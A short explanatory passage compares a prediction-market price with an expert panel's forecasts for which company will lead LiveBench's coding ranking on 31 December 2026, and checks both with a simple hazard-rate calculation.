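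Markets and experts can disagree even when both know the current scores. Kalshi has a market on which company will lead the coding ranking of the benchmark LiveBench on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in late August that traders were paying nearly 60 cents for the contract on Anthropic, whose Fable 5 led by two points. An eight-member expert panel's median estimates were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company not on Kalshi's list would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

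The hazard formula provides a check on both forecasts. With 126 days left until 31 December, and first place on Epoch's index passing between companies about once every 120 days, Anthropic had a chance of e^(−126/120) = 35% of keeping the lead throughout. This is almost the same as the panel's forecast. But Anthropic could also lose first place and regain it by 31 December, so its chance of being first on that date was probably somewhat higher, and the traders may not have been far wrong.
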